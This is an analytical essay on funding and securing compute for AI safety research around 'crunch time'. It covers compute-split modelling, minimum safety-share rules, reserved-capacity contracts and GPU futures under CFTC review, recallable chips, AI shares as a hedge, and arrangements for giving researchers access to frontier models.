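Extra safety compute has to come from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance, and reduces danger 25% more per unit of compute, but it also postpones the finished system and its benefits to customers. The better source depends on how much of capability research's compute customers can use once the research no longer needs it. If they can use all of it, delay deprives them of a lot, so the safety compute should come from customers. If they can use none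 of it, some should come from capability research as well.

The answer also reverses if capability research initially takes more than 64% of compute. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, but Gan reads it as a reason to take extra safety compute from capability research.

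The timing of the spending makes a large difference. The results below assume that capability research stays at 50% and that all the extra safety compute comes from customers' share.

| Rule | Safety share | Catastrophe, if 75% at full speed | Catastrophe, if 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| Constant extra safety | 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| Front-loaded safety | More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% | 14% |

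Front-loading cuts *H* by about half in both of the last two columns, though the results look very different. These probabilities come from a model whose dangers are assumed. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the 75% risk to 40%. If the pause would lower it only to 50%, front-loading safety research leaves the risk at 58% instead of 51%.

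A rule that cuts safety's share of compute once, from 25.8% to 5%, achieves most of the gain and brings the risk to 52%. By the model's dates, the cut comes about a year into the 18 months, so front-loading here means a year of heavy safety work followed by six months of light work. Three quarters of the danger at full speed arrives in roughly the last three months, and research done that late can do little to reduce it.

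Gan gives two main reasons for front-loading. First, knowledge gained early protects more of what follows. Second, customers lose less when a given share of compute goes to safety at the start, because the lab has fewer chips then and its models are worse. With the baseline numbers in Gan's timing formula, the second reason accounts for most of the first year's decline in safety compute relative to customers' compute, while the shrinking danger accounts for well under a fifth.

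The model leaves out much of the case for waiting. Better AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end of the period, but in the baseline it doesn't speed up safety research at all. Learning also depends on the share of compute that safety gets, not on the number of GPU-hours. The lab learns as much from a 5% share in the first month as in the last, when that share contains eight times as many GPU-hours. The research done per GPU-hour therefore falls by seven eighths, whereas Cotra's plan relies on it rising.

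Gan tests some departures from these assumptions. The case for front-loading could reverse only if safety research became more than 3.16 times as productive over the period, and even that might not be enough. But if safety research gets the same tenfold boost as capability research, and its compute-driven part grows with the square root of the lab's total compute, then under the same timing formula safety compute should rise relative to customers' compute for roughly the first year. Whether to front-load within crunch time therefore depends on how much AI will help safety research, which is also the main uncertainty in the deferral rule.

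Using more safety compute early in crunch time than later is compatible with Cotra's rising schedule, which covers the period before crunch time. A lab could raise the share of its compute that goes to safety for years, reach a peak when AI begins to automate research, and cut back later. On this view, a reserve should be ready at the start of crunch time, and its owner should use it quickly.

The reserve would also have to be large. Under the single-switch rule, the safety compute above the 5% baseline adds up to about five and a half months of the lab's entire starting compute capacity. At Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026, that would cost around $18 billion. A charitable funder could pay for part of that at most, so the reserve would have to come mainly from labs or governments.

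### Committing before anyone knows what will work

Gan tests how much harm an early commitment does by comparing 13 hypotheses about how safety research works. They differ, for example, in how productive the research is and whether its results carry over to stronger models. The regulator has to fix one constant split of compute before learning which hypothesis is true. It picks the split with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to an informed choice.

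In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, not knowing how well the safety research will turn out raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points. The main reason is that customers lose the same amount from a given split whatever the research achieves, so the regulator knows beforehand which splits it can allow. Among those, nearly the same split is best in every case.

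The risk of catastrophe can be high even when the regulator loses little through ignorance. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chosen split lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 97.9% to 96.8%, but no other split within the regulator's budget does better.

The exception is safety work that also advances capabilities. If each unit of safety compute speeds up capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would, committing early can lose up to 5.9 points. In that version, better models arrive sooner, which offsets some of customers' losses, and an informed regulator would have used that slack to set aside more compute for safety. The mistake is therefore committing too little compute, which is a reason to make a reserve easy to enlarge but gives little reason to delay it.

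The result covers only part of the problem a lab faces. Gan tested early commitment only for constant splits, not for the front-loaded rule that reaches 51%. The model also treats all compute as interchangeable, while a real reserve might consist of chips that turn out to be poorly suited to the research.

### A minimum safety share instead of a reserve

A government could avoid the storage problem by requiring developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety at all times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose this in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, as one of several ways to slow AI development in the United States. In their example, each company would spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on what they call transparent safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including capability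 research. If research pace depends on compute as it does in Gan's model, a lab that now spends half its compute on capability research would slow to about a third of its current pace. The government would adjust the minimums as it measured how capable models had become.

Lifland and colleagues propose a way to audit safety compute without judging whether each project is about safety or capabilities. Auditors with access to the companies would check how much compute went to each use, and each company would have to publish all the code and results from its safety share, with limited exceptions. A company could use that compute to improve its models, but its competitors would get the improvements too. This deals with much of Cotra's concern that regulators lack the expertise to classify research team by team. The exceptions would need care, because some safety research is dangerous to publish,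 but a company could try to use the same exceptions to keep capability work secret.

A minimum share has several advantages over a reserve. It grows with the developer's compute, whereas a fixed stock of chips could shrink from 25% of that compute to 1.6% in two years. The developer uses the compute as it goes, so no GPU-hours are wasted and nobody has to decide when crunch time has begun. Safety teams get used to working at scale, and auditors can spot a shortfall within months.

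But a flat minimum doesn't provide a surge. At 25%, it is less than the third or more that Gan's front-loaded rule starts with, and a regulator who wanted more at that point would have to raise the minimum just when developers would fight it hardest. A minimum also needs a law, or an agreement of the kind that Cotra expected to run into antitrust trouble, whereas a single developer can set up a reserve without either. And if the government repeals the minimum or a developer defies it, safety research gets nothing more from it, while chips or money held by someone else would still be available.

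## Reserved-capacity contracts and compute futures

A developer that wants compute at crunch time can sign a contract now, usually for much less money upfront than the chips would cost. A reserved-capacity contract requires a seller to provide GPU-hours on agreed dates. A compute future, which several American exchanges are trying to launch, pays the buyer when GPU rental prices rise but does not provide any compute.

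### How developers buy compute ahead

A developer renting on demand pays by the hour for whatever chips a provider has free, without reserving any. The other common contracts secure compute further in advance.

| Contract | What the buyer secures | How far ahead | If the buyer doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | Chips for the current hour | Not at all | It stops paying |
| Dated capacity block | Particular chips between two dates | Weeks | It has already paid |
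| Committed-spend discount | A lower price, usually with no guarantee of chips | One to three years | It still owes the agreed minimum |
| Take-or-pay contract | Particular chips for a long term | Several years | It still owes the full rent |

In 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) sold capacity blocks that lasted up to about six months and could be booked up to eight weeks ahead. Customers paid in full upfront and couldn't cancel. Cotra thinks the plan to redirect AI labor could work in a crunch time as short as roughly six months, so one block might cover a crunch time of that length. But somebody would have to recognize crunch time within weeks and then find a block for sale while rivals were looking too. AWS also gave discounts to customers who committed to spending for one or three years, but these commitments did not reserve capacity.

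Large developers mostly sign long contracts for compute. Smalera (2026), in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different*, points out that the best-known private AI companies used contracts to leave the hourly market years ago. Many of these deals are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity.

Such a contract is hard to use as a reserve mainly because nobody knows when crunch time will start. At $2.50 an hour, keeping 10,000 GPUs under contract for three years costs $657 million, though a six-month crunch would use only $109.5 million of that. In the meantime, the holder needs to do something useful with the chips, or sublet them if the contract allows it. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), a preprint on how to price these deals, describes AWS reservations as partly transferable and notes that some contracts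 can't be resold at all.

A reservation also normally specifies the chip, so it loses value as newer chips do more work per hour. A buyer could negotiate the right to switch to newer chips at a fixed exchange rate, but the seller would presumably charge for that right.

### When the seller doesn't deliver

Standard remedies return some of the buyer's money but don't replace the compute. The same preprint cites AWS, which credits customers with 10% to 25% of their monthly fees when service falls short, and CoreWeave, which refunds them in proportion to the service they missed.

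Suppose a lab has reserved 10,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour, and the seller fails to provide them for a month when the market price is $5. A full refund for those 7.3 million GPU-hours returns $18.25 million, but replacing them costs $36.5 million, if that many GPUs are available at all. The seller could refund the lab and rent the same chips to someone else for twice as much, so, like the lab, it has made a promise that becomes expensive to keep just when it matters. A contract could address this by making the seller pay the market price of any GPU-hours it fails to deliver. A court might award that much for a deliberate breach even without such a clause, but probably not until crunch time was over.

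Sellers can also go bankrupt. According to the preprint, specialist GPU-rental companies kept operating through large swings in H100 rents between 2022 and 2025, while some companies that began in cryptocurrency mining, such as Compute North, failed. In the preprint's pricing model, bankruptcy becomes more likely as a seller's chips become obsolete and earn less. If that is right, sellers will tend to fail when rents are low and replacement compute is cheap. At crunch time rents would probably be high, and the greater danger would be that a solvent seller withholds its chips because it has a better use for them.

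### The planned CME futures

Compute rental prices were volatile enough in 2026 to make price protection valuable. A futures contract lets a buyer fix a price today for a later month.

CME Group, a large American exchange operator, plans to offer two compute futures contracts, one based on rental prices for H100 GPUs and the other for B200 GPUs. Silicon Data, a startup that collects rental prices, will supply the price index for each. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU running around the clock for an average month. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) provides for 36 consecutive monthly contracts at a time. If trading started in January 2027, buyers could fix prices as far ahead as December 2029, well past OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher.

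The parties settle the contracts in cash, paying the price difference instead of delivering chips. A buyer at $2.50 receives $365 per contract if the index ends at $3 and pays $365 if it ends at $2.

CME intended to start trading compute futures on October 5, 2026. On September 21 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets, extended its review by 45 days to November 9, as 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) reports. The CFTC said the contracts raised novel or complex issues. Argus Media, reporting on an oil contract, describes an approval process in which the CFTC has 45 days and can add 45 more for such issues. If the compute contracts went through the same process, the CFTC could not extend its review past November 9 without CME's consent.

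CME consented to a further 60 days in a letter on November 4, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026). In return, it asked that no other regulated exchange be allowed to list a similar contract during the extension. The extension runs to about January 8, 2027, so as of early December the contracts remain under review and can't be expected to trade before 2027.

### Why the regulator hesitated

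The CFTC's main concern about compute derivatives is the price index behind them. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the agency says that most spending on compute goes through private deals at undisclosed prices. Rents also vary widely by provider, region and type of contract, and a few large suppliers may be able to influence them. The agency asks whether a provider could move an index by changing its advertised rate or by steering chips toward or away from a marketplace that the index uses. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that more than 100 responses had arrived by late October.

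A made-up example shows why a thin market is a problem. Suppose a month's index is calculated from a million GPU-hours of short-term rentals. Somebody who overpaid by 50 cents for each GPU-hour would spend an extra $500,000, and the payout on a futures position of 43.8 million GPU-hours would rise by $21.9 million.

Andrawes Bahou, who runs the data company Compute Desk, told the CFTC that indexes based on on-demand and short-term rentals were likely to be manipulated. Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, says Silicon Data's indexes are robust and draw on many providers (Kutler 2026, *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*). Both have a financial interest in the question, since Compute Desk supplies an index for a rival contract and DRW has invested in Silicon Data. But Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, also thinks the central issue is how the index is built, because related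 companies can create an impression of demand by trading with each other in an illiquid market.

CME has several competitors:

| Exchange | Basis of the contract | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) | Ornn's index of GPU rents | Announced in May 2026 |
| ICE | NATIVX's index of compute and connectivity, adjusted for energy use | Announced in July 2026 |
| Architect's American Innovation Exchange | Compute costs for several makes and models of GPU | Announced in 2026 |
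| Nodal Exchange | Compute Desk's index, covering Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips | Announced in September 2026 |
| Kalshi | Ornn's index, for the A100, H200 and B200 | Trading by July 2026 |

*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the details of Nodal's plan. Kalshi, best known as a prediction market, offers weekly and monthly contracts up to a year ahead. In December 2026, they reach only to the end of 2027, which may be too short for a safety reserve. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained that the CFTC was putting CME through a long review when Kalshi already had a similar product, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026).

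None of these exchanges seems to be planning a contract that delivers chips. The CFTC expects most compute derivatives to settle in cash at first, because of the infrastructure that physical delivery would require.

### What sets the price when nobody can store the goods

For a commodity that people can store, today's price largely determines the price for later delivery. The usual formula is

F = S·e⁽ʳ⁺ᵘ⁾ᵀ,

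where *F* is the price agreed now for delivery in *T* years, *S* is today's price, *r* is the annual interest rate and *u* is the annual cost of storage as a fraction of the price. If some copper costs $100 today, interest is 5% and storage is 3%, the price for delivery in a year should be about $108.33.

If a buyer offers $120 instead, a trader can borrow $100, buy the copper, store it for a year and deliver it for a riskless profit of $11.67. Traders will keep doing this until the gap closes. If the price for later delivery is too low, people who hold copper can sell it now and agree to buy it back later. *An Introduction to Financial Derivatives* (2026), a set of lecture notes, points out that pricing a forward contract this way requires no model of how the commodity's price will move.

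This argument fails for compute because a trader who rents an H100 today has nothing to deliver next June. The price for June could be $5 while today's is $2.50, and no riskless trade would push the two prices closer together.

Traders can still link the price of chips to the price of renting them. They could buy chips and sell the GPU-hours in advance for every month of the chips' lives. If this brought in far more than the cost of the chips, power and buildings, more people would do it and rents would fall. This limits the average rent over several years, but in a shortage the rent in any one month could still be far above that average.

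A post in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* explains how to derive a future rate from current rates for leases of different lengths. If a six-month lease costs $2.50 an hour and a twelve-month lease costs $2.80, the second six months effectively cost $3.10, ignoring interest. But a trader who wants only those months has to lease the whole year and sublet the first half. Where contracts forbid subletting, nothing forces the market rate for those months to match $3.10.

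The price of a compute future depends partly on what people expect rents to be and how much they will pay to avoid risk. Electricity is the closest precedent. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing 2026) applies a 2002 model of electricity futures by Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon, in which the futures price can exceed the expected price when demand varies and prices tend to spike. For example, if there is a 90% chance that an H100 will rent for $2.50 an hour and a 10% chance that it will rent for $15, the expected rent is $3.75. Buyers who couldn't survive a $15 rent might agree to pay $4.25. The extra 50 cents is a risk premium, which would come to $21.9 million on 43.8 million GPU-hours.

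Crunch time could well cause such a spike. A funder that buys futures to prepare for it will pay a price that reflects how likely traders already think it is, plus any premium. The funder can expect to profit only if it thinks crunch time is more likely, or nearer, than other traders do. It might reasonably accept a loss on average in return for having money when safety research most needs it, as people do when they buy insurance.

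Obsolescence lowers rental prices. The preprint on capacity contracts models a chip as losing value at 25% a year after its successor arrives. On that basis alone, an H100 that rents for $2.50 now would rent for about $1.95 in a year. But H100 rents rose sharply over the past year. The model's depreciation rates exclude swings in demand by design, and those swings are the main risk for anyone hedging against crunch time.

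### A hedge for 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a lab plans to rent 10,000 H100s for six months, and futures for each of those months trade at $2.50 per GPU-hour. It buys 10,000 contracts for each month, or 60,000 in all. They cover 43.8 million GPU-hours, worth $109.5 million. The table assumes that the lab's rent always equals the index.

| Rent during the six months | Cost of the chips | Gain or loss on the futures | Net cost |
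|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | $54.75 million | −$54.75 million | $109.5 million |
| $2.50 | $109.5 million | 0 | $109.5 million |
| $5.00 | $219 million | $109.5 million | $109.5 million |

Unlike cash, the futures gain value as rental prices rise, but they give the lab no right to any chips. If every owner of a large cluster kept it for their own use at crunch time, the lab would have an extra $109.5 million but no large cluster to rent. The index might also become unreliable, because it would be based on the few rentals still taking place.

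The lab also needs spare cash, because futures exchanges collect losses daily. If prices halved before the six months began, the lab could have to pay up to $54.75 million before it saved anything on rent. A charity that couldn't raise the money would have to close the hedge and would then have no protection if prices recovered.

The lab's rent will differ from the index. The CME indexes track on-demand prices, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*. But a lab at crunch time would want large clusters, whose rents don't always move with the rents of small ones.

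The mismatch is worse if the lab needs a newer chip. Suppose it hedges with H100 futures but then rents B200s. The H100's price rises from $2.50 to $3, while the B200's rises from $6 to $9. The hedge gains $21.9 million, but the B200s cost an extra $131.4 million, six times the gain. Buying B200 futures would solve this for now, but Xing puts Nvidia's product cycle at 18 to 24 months, so the best chip of 2029 may not have an index yet.

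A position this size could also be hard to buy. CME set the minimum for block trades, which large traders negotiate privately, at just five contracts. That suggests it expects a small market at first. If the lab's own buying pushed up the price, each extra cent would cost it $438,000. The exchange might also have to cap how many contracts one trader can hold. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) note in *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* that there is no settled way to set such limits for something that nobody can store and that suppliers mostly commit in private.

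Futures carry less default risk than a reservation because a clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and pays the winning side even if the losing side can't pay. The lab depends on the clearing house instead, which is probably safer than depending on one chip-rental company.

### What it would cost to back out

Reserved-capacity contracts and compute futures can secure compute for a lab as a whole or protect its budget, but they do much less to commit that compute to safety research.

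| Contract | Cost of switching to capability research | Cost of getting out altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Dated capacity block | None | The price already paid, minus anything from resale |
| Committed-spend discount | None | The unspent minimum |
| Take-or-pay contract | None | The remaining rent, minus anything from subletting |
| Futures | None, since the gains are cash | Trading costs, plus any losses so far |

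A take-or-pay contract makes a lab owe a lot of money if it walks away, but doesn't commit it to using the compute for safety research. The payment obligation protects the seller, who doesn't care what the chips are used for. A lab could sign a $10 billion contract, announce it as a reserve for safety research and run capability experiments on it from the first day without breaching any term. The lab would owe the same amount either way, so it would lose nothing by reversing its commitment except some of its reputation. In the earlier example, the loss from reversing had to be more than 4.

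Subletting can make it profitable for a lab to go back on its commitment. If rents double, the lab in the hedging example could collect $219 million for capacity that costs it $109.5 million. Markets that make compute easier to trade would strengthen this incentive. Kelly Littlepage, chief executive of the trading company OneChronos, argues in Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) that every buyer will become a potential reseller once compute has a spot market. Being able to resell makes a reservation cheaper to hold, but also easier to abandon. Forbidding resale would stop the lab from selling its reserve, but the lab could still use the chips for its other work.

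Futures are even easier to reverse. Selling all 60,000 contracts at CME's standard fee for non-members would cost $330,000, or 0.3% of their initial value. If prices had doubled, the lab would be left with $109.5 million to spend as it liked.

A lab's contract to reserve chips could require that they be used only for safety research. But the lab and the seller could agree to delete that clause at any time, and a seller has little reason to refuse a large customer. The restriction would hold only if someone else had a right to object, such as a third party that held the contract.

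An outside safety organization that rented capacity in its own name would avoid much of this problem, because the lab would have no claim on the chips. Its best contract would last several years and let it sublet the capacity until crunch time, switch to newer chips and collect the market price of anything the seller failed to deliver. It should also prefer a seller that doesn't train frontier models, since a competing developer would have the strongest reason to keep the chips.

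## Chips that can be recalled, and access to the models they run

A funder could also buy chips instead of leasing them, and rent them out until crunch time, as Cotra suggested. Rented chips are recallable capacity if the owner can take them back at short notice. The owner doesn't depend on a seller to deliver chips at crunch time, and rent covers most of the cost of holding them until then. But the chips are of little use without good models to run on them, and developers may refuse to provide those models.

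### How a recall works

Cloud companies already recall capacity routinely. AWS's *Amazon EC2 announces interruptible Capacity Reservations* (2025) introduced a feature that lets a customer lend reserved servers to other teams in its own organization and take them back at any time. AWS's *Optimize unused capacity with Amazon EC2 interruptible capacity reservations* gives the example of a financial company whose trading team reserves 100 servers and lends 60 to an analytics team. When markets become volatile, the trading team recalls all 60. The analytics team gets two minutes' warning, saves its work and shuts down, and the trading team has the servers back within a few minutes. The example uses ordinary servers, but the steps for GPUs would be similar.

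AWS also rents spare capacity to outside customers and can take it back on two minutes' notice, and Microsoft and Google sell equivalents, according to Usage AI's *AWS Spot Instances*. This is closer to Cotra's proposal, in which the funder would also rent to outsiders.

Redirecting chips to safety research would take five steps. The times below are rough guesses.

| Step | What has to happen | Time |
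|---|---|---|
| Notice | The owner tells the tenant to leave | Two minutes to a month, depending on the lease |
| Saving work | The tenant copies its unfinished work to storage | Minutes |
| Clearing the machine | The owner wipes it and checks for anything the tenant left behind | Hours or days |
| Loading models | The owner copies a model onto each server | Minutes, if it has permission |
| Starting research | Staff launch their experiments | Days if they have prepared, months if they haven't |

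A recall destroys little of the tenant's work. If a tenant with 10,000 GPUs saves its progress every hour and gets no warning, it loses half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is $12,500. The tenant's main cost is finding other chips, which will be expensive if the recall comes at crunch time. Loading a model is also quick, since a server that reads 2 gigabytes a second can load a 500-gigabyte model in about four minutes.

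A safety reserve can give tenants much more than two minutes' notice. If crunch time lasts six months, the funder loses 4% of its GPU-hours by giving a week's notice and a sixth by giving a month's. Tenants should pay more for a longer warning. The funder could also rent out its chips by the month at ordinary rates and recall them by not renewing the leases.

A lab can do the same thing internally with a priority queue. Programs that schedule jobs on large clusters, such as Slurm and Kubernetes, can stop a low-priority job when a higher-priority one arrives. A lab could run capability experiments at low priority on some of its chips and let safety jobs displace them. In Gan's model, safety jobs would delay new capabilities only if they took compute from capability research.

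Such a queue takes almost no effort to set up or undo, because the lab can change the priorities whenever it likes. Likewise, a lab that owns recallable chips can call them back for capability research as easily as for safety research.

### What it costs to keep chips recallable

Tenants pay a firm rent for chips they are sure to keep and a lower, interruptible rent for chips they might lose. The yearly cost of recallable capacity is the gap between the two rents multiplied by the number of GPU-hours. For example, 10,000 GPUs provide 87.6 million GPU-hours a year. If the firm rent is $2.50 per GPU-hour and the interruptible rent is $1.75, keeping those GPUs recallable costs $65.7 million a year.

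| What the owner does | Rent received in a year | Rent forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Rents all the chips firmly | $219 million | None |
| Rents them interruptibly, with no gaps between tenants | $153.3 million | $65.7 million |
| Rents them interruptibly, with tenants 90% of the time | $138 million | $81 million |
| Leaves them idle | None | $219 million |

The same 30% discount would cost $72 million a year at the $2.74 an hour that EconoTimes reported for an H100 in mid-October. The right discount for a safety reserve is hard to guess. Tenants might accept a small one because the owner may recall the chips only once in several years. They might also want a large one, because a recall would come when replacements cost the most.

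Whether the right to recall is worth its price depends on how long the funder waits. Suppose crunch time begins after *T* years and lasts six months. A funder that signs long, firm leases instead earns an extra 75 cents per GPU-hour while it waits. During crunch time its own chips stay with their tenants at $2.50, and it has to rent other chips at the market price. Ignoring interest, the recallable chips work out cheaper if that price is above

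$2.50 + $1.50 × *T*.

The threshold is $4 after one year and $7 after three. But if nobody will rent out a large cluster at crunch time, the recallable chips are worth having regardless of the formula's result.

The owner also has to replace aging chips. Lenders often assume that GPUs lose their value over six years, according to The Information. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave, which has an interest in the matter, says that much older chips still earn strong returns. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, 10,000 of them cost $400 million, and replacing them every six years costs $66.7 million a year. After that, the interruptible rent of $153.3 million a year leaves $86.6 million for power, space, staff and a return on the investment.

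A safety reserve may need newer chips than an ordinary chip rental business does, since old ones may be unable to run the latest models. Replacing them every three years would cost another $66.7 million a year. With the forgone rent included, the reserve would cost about $132 million a year, not counting any income from selling old chips.

*Just Compute*, a proposal for a nonprofit that would buy advanced chips for research in AI safety and other fields, partly to leave fewer for AI labs, began with the idea of running a data center. Its author later conceded that this was probably "way too much overhead". A funder would more likely pay an operator to house its chips, so another company would physically control them even if a trust owned them. A small research group has simpler options, such as buying a single machine in installments. Fortune's *AI startup B3 has found a compute niche with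 a rent-to-own model* (2026) describes a company that sells academics a machine with Nvidia's H200 chips from $54,516, with 30% down and the rest paid over five years.

Renting the chips to AI labs before crunch time would also help those labs build more capable models. Recalling the chips would then slow the labs down and provide compute for safety research, but only after the labs had benefited for years.

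### Holding AI shares instead

Cotra's looser hedge is to hold shares in Nvidia or other AI companies. A funder who does this needs no data center or tenants and can sell the shares within days. The shares protect the funder only if they rise about as fast as rents. In the following made-up cases, the funder starts with $30 million of shares.

| What happens | Value of the shares | Rent per GPU-hour | GPU-hours the funder can buy |
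|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $30 million | $3 | 10 million |
| Shares and rents both triple | $90 million | $9 | 10 million |
| Shares triple and rents rise fivefold | $90 million | $15 | 6 million |
| Shares fall 80% and rents halve | $6 million | $1.50 | 4 million |
| Shares triple, but nobody will rent out chips | $90 million | None offered | None |

A temporary spike in rents may also do little for share prices. Investors value a company on many years of expected profits, so its shares could gain much less than fivefold from six months of very high rents.

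A crash is a realistic possibility. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, collected comments on the chance that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading labs would lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported Claude's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher. Another replied that funding might matter much less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. But tighter credit, for example, could bring AI shares down while AI kept advancing, so funding might still matter. A government could also shut down a leading company, as Chen mentions, while its rivals carried on.

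Many safety funders already have a lot of money invested in AI. Chen suspects that this includes Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the main donors in the field. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and links it to two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. For donors like these, Nvidia shares would mostly add to a position they already hold. They are more exposed to rationing, which money can't solve, so they have a reason to hold some actual chips. Futures hedge the price of compute more directly than shares do, but they don't protect against rationing.

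### Who will supply the model

A funder with 10,000 chips at crunch time would still need an AI good enough to do research. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the leading company might keep its best systems for internal use and sell only models slightly better than its competitors'. Even if it sold its best model, outsiders might not be able to afford it.

She expected the start of crunch time to be fairly open. In October 2025 she thought that the leading companies would be within about a month of each other, and that none had much protection from competition. Prices a year later fit that view. In *A Change in AI Strategy*, Tunguz (2026) says models have become a commodity. Prices had fallen by 41% while usage rose by 50%, and OpenAI had cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80%. But these prices cover only the models that companies choose to sell, so they are weak evidence about the models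 companies keep to themselves.

The gap could widen later, because AI that improves AI may raise the growth rate. Under steady exponential growth, the ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's stays the same. But suppose a company's capability is inversely proportional to the number of months it has left before some milestone. A leader with 12 months left is 8% ahead of a rival with 13. Eleven months later, the leader has one month left, the rival has two, and the leader is twice as capable.

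This also limits the most obvious fallback, running open-weight models, which a funder can load onto its chips without anyone's permission. In the same example, an open model that trails the leader by six months is two-thirds as capable when the leader has a year to go, but only one-seventh as capable when the leader has a month to go. A reserve that relied on open models would therefore fall behind fastest late in crunch time.

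Cotra thought the companies' willingness to sell would depend mainly on competition. A company far ahead of its rivals could afford to give up revenue and use its AI to build better AI in secret, but one with close rivals and investors who wanted quarterly earnings would have to keep selling.

### Putting a developer's weights on outside chips

Cotra's funder would have to make deals with developers to get the latest models onto its own GPUs. A developer has a good reason to refuse, because the data-center operator, the funder's staff and anyone who broke into either organization's systems might be able to copy the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them has the whole model. Copying 500 gigabytes of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over an hour.

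Recallable chips carry an extra risk because a previous user could have left behind hidden software that copies whatever the next user loads. Wiping the disks might not remove software hidden in the code that starts the machine, so a cautious developer might insist on new hardware.

Developers run models on hardware that others own when they need the capacity badly enough. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* describes how Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data center from xAI, a direct competitor. The fee was to rise to $1.25 billion a month for about 220,000 GPUs, or roughly $7.80 per GPU-hour. The deal let Anthropic lift the limits it had recently placed on subscribers, presumably by running Claude there. An entire building under one long contract is easier to secure than 10,000 chips that have passed between tenants, but the deal suggests that developers will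 accept some risk of theft to get the compute they need.

It also suggests a bargain in which the funder would lend its chips to a developer short of compute, and the developer would in return run its best model for the funder's researchers, on whichever hardware the developer trusted. The weights would never leave the developer's control. Ten thousand chips are less than 5% of Colossus 1, though, so the funder shouldn't expect to dictate terms.

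### Credits, contract rights or a place inside the lab

Safety research that uses AI only as a tool favors different arrangements from research that studies the AI itself. People who use an AI to design vaccines or look for flaws in software need it to answer questions and run programs, but they don't need its weights. Researchers usually do need the weights to examine an AI's internal workings or retrain it to see how its behavior changes.

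| Arrangement | Security | Research access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| API credits | Good, since the weights stay with the developer | Queries and sometimes limited retraining, on models the public can buy | Researchers pick their topics, but the developer can see their queries and change the terms |
| A contract right to the best internal model | Good, though outsiders learn what the model can do | Queries to the strongest model, and more if the contract provides for it | Depends on the developer admitting that the model exists |
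| A reserve inside the lab | Good, if the new researchers are trustworthy | Potentially everything, including the weights | Poor, since the lab controls the staff and the chips |
| The developer's model on the funder's chips | Weakest | Everything the license allows | Strongest |

API credits are prepaid use of a model that the developer runs. They are easy to buy and already common. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. The same money would rent 10,000 GPUs for two hours at $2.50 per GPU per hour. Credits in dollars lose value if the developer raises its prices, and credits for a particular model lose value as better models appear. Credits meant to last should therefore cover a fixed amount of work by whichever of the developer's public models is newest when they are used.

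Even that wouldn't give the funder access to a model the developer keeps to itself. The funder would need a contractual right to the developer's "best internal model", a term that would have to be defined as carefully as the denominator of a compute pledge. It might cover any model that the developer's own researchers have used for more than two weeks, at the speed and price that internal teams get. The developer could still keep a model secret or give outsiders a slower version. To deter a breach, damages would have to exceed what the developer gained from the secrecy, which at a critical point in AI development could be more than any court would award. The contract should also specify what happens if a government forbids access.

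Running the reserve inside the lab avoids most of these problems. Researchers can study the weights without moving them and use models the lab hasn't announced. But this arrangement also gives the lab the most control. It can reassign the staff, delay their jobs or decide that a product test counts as safety research, and an outside funder would find it hard to prevent any of this. The reasonable division is to do work on the models themselves inside the lab and use credits or contract rights to supply independent teams that only need AI labor. Those teams can also test some of the lab's conclusions.

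### Staff and calendar time

There are too few people to direct the money and chips now available. 80,000 Hours warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the field's new money might take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. Hiring juniors helps only up to a point because new recruits need experienced managers, who are also scarce, as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving explains in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. AI might do some of this work at crunch time, but Cotra worried that it could become excellent at technical research while remaining unreliable at judging grants.

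*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes funding automated safety research in stages. A team would first get about $5 million, including $3 million for compute, to show that spending more on an automated research process produces more safety. The team and the funder would agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough. If the team succeeded, it would get $14 million, including $10 million to scale up the process, and then $108 million, including $100 million to scale it up further. The last two grants might be only a few months apart.

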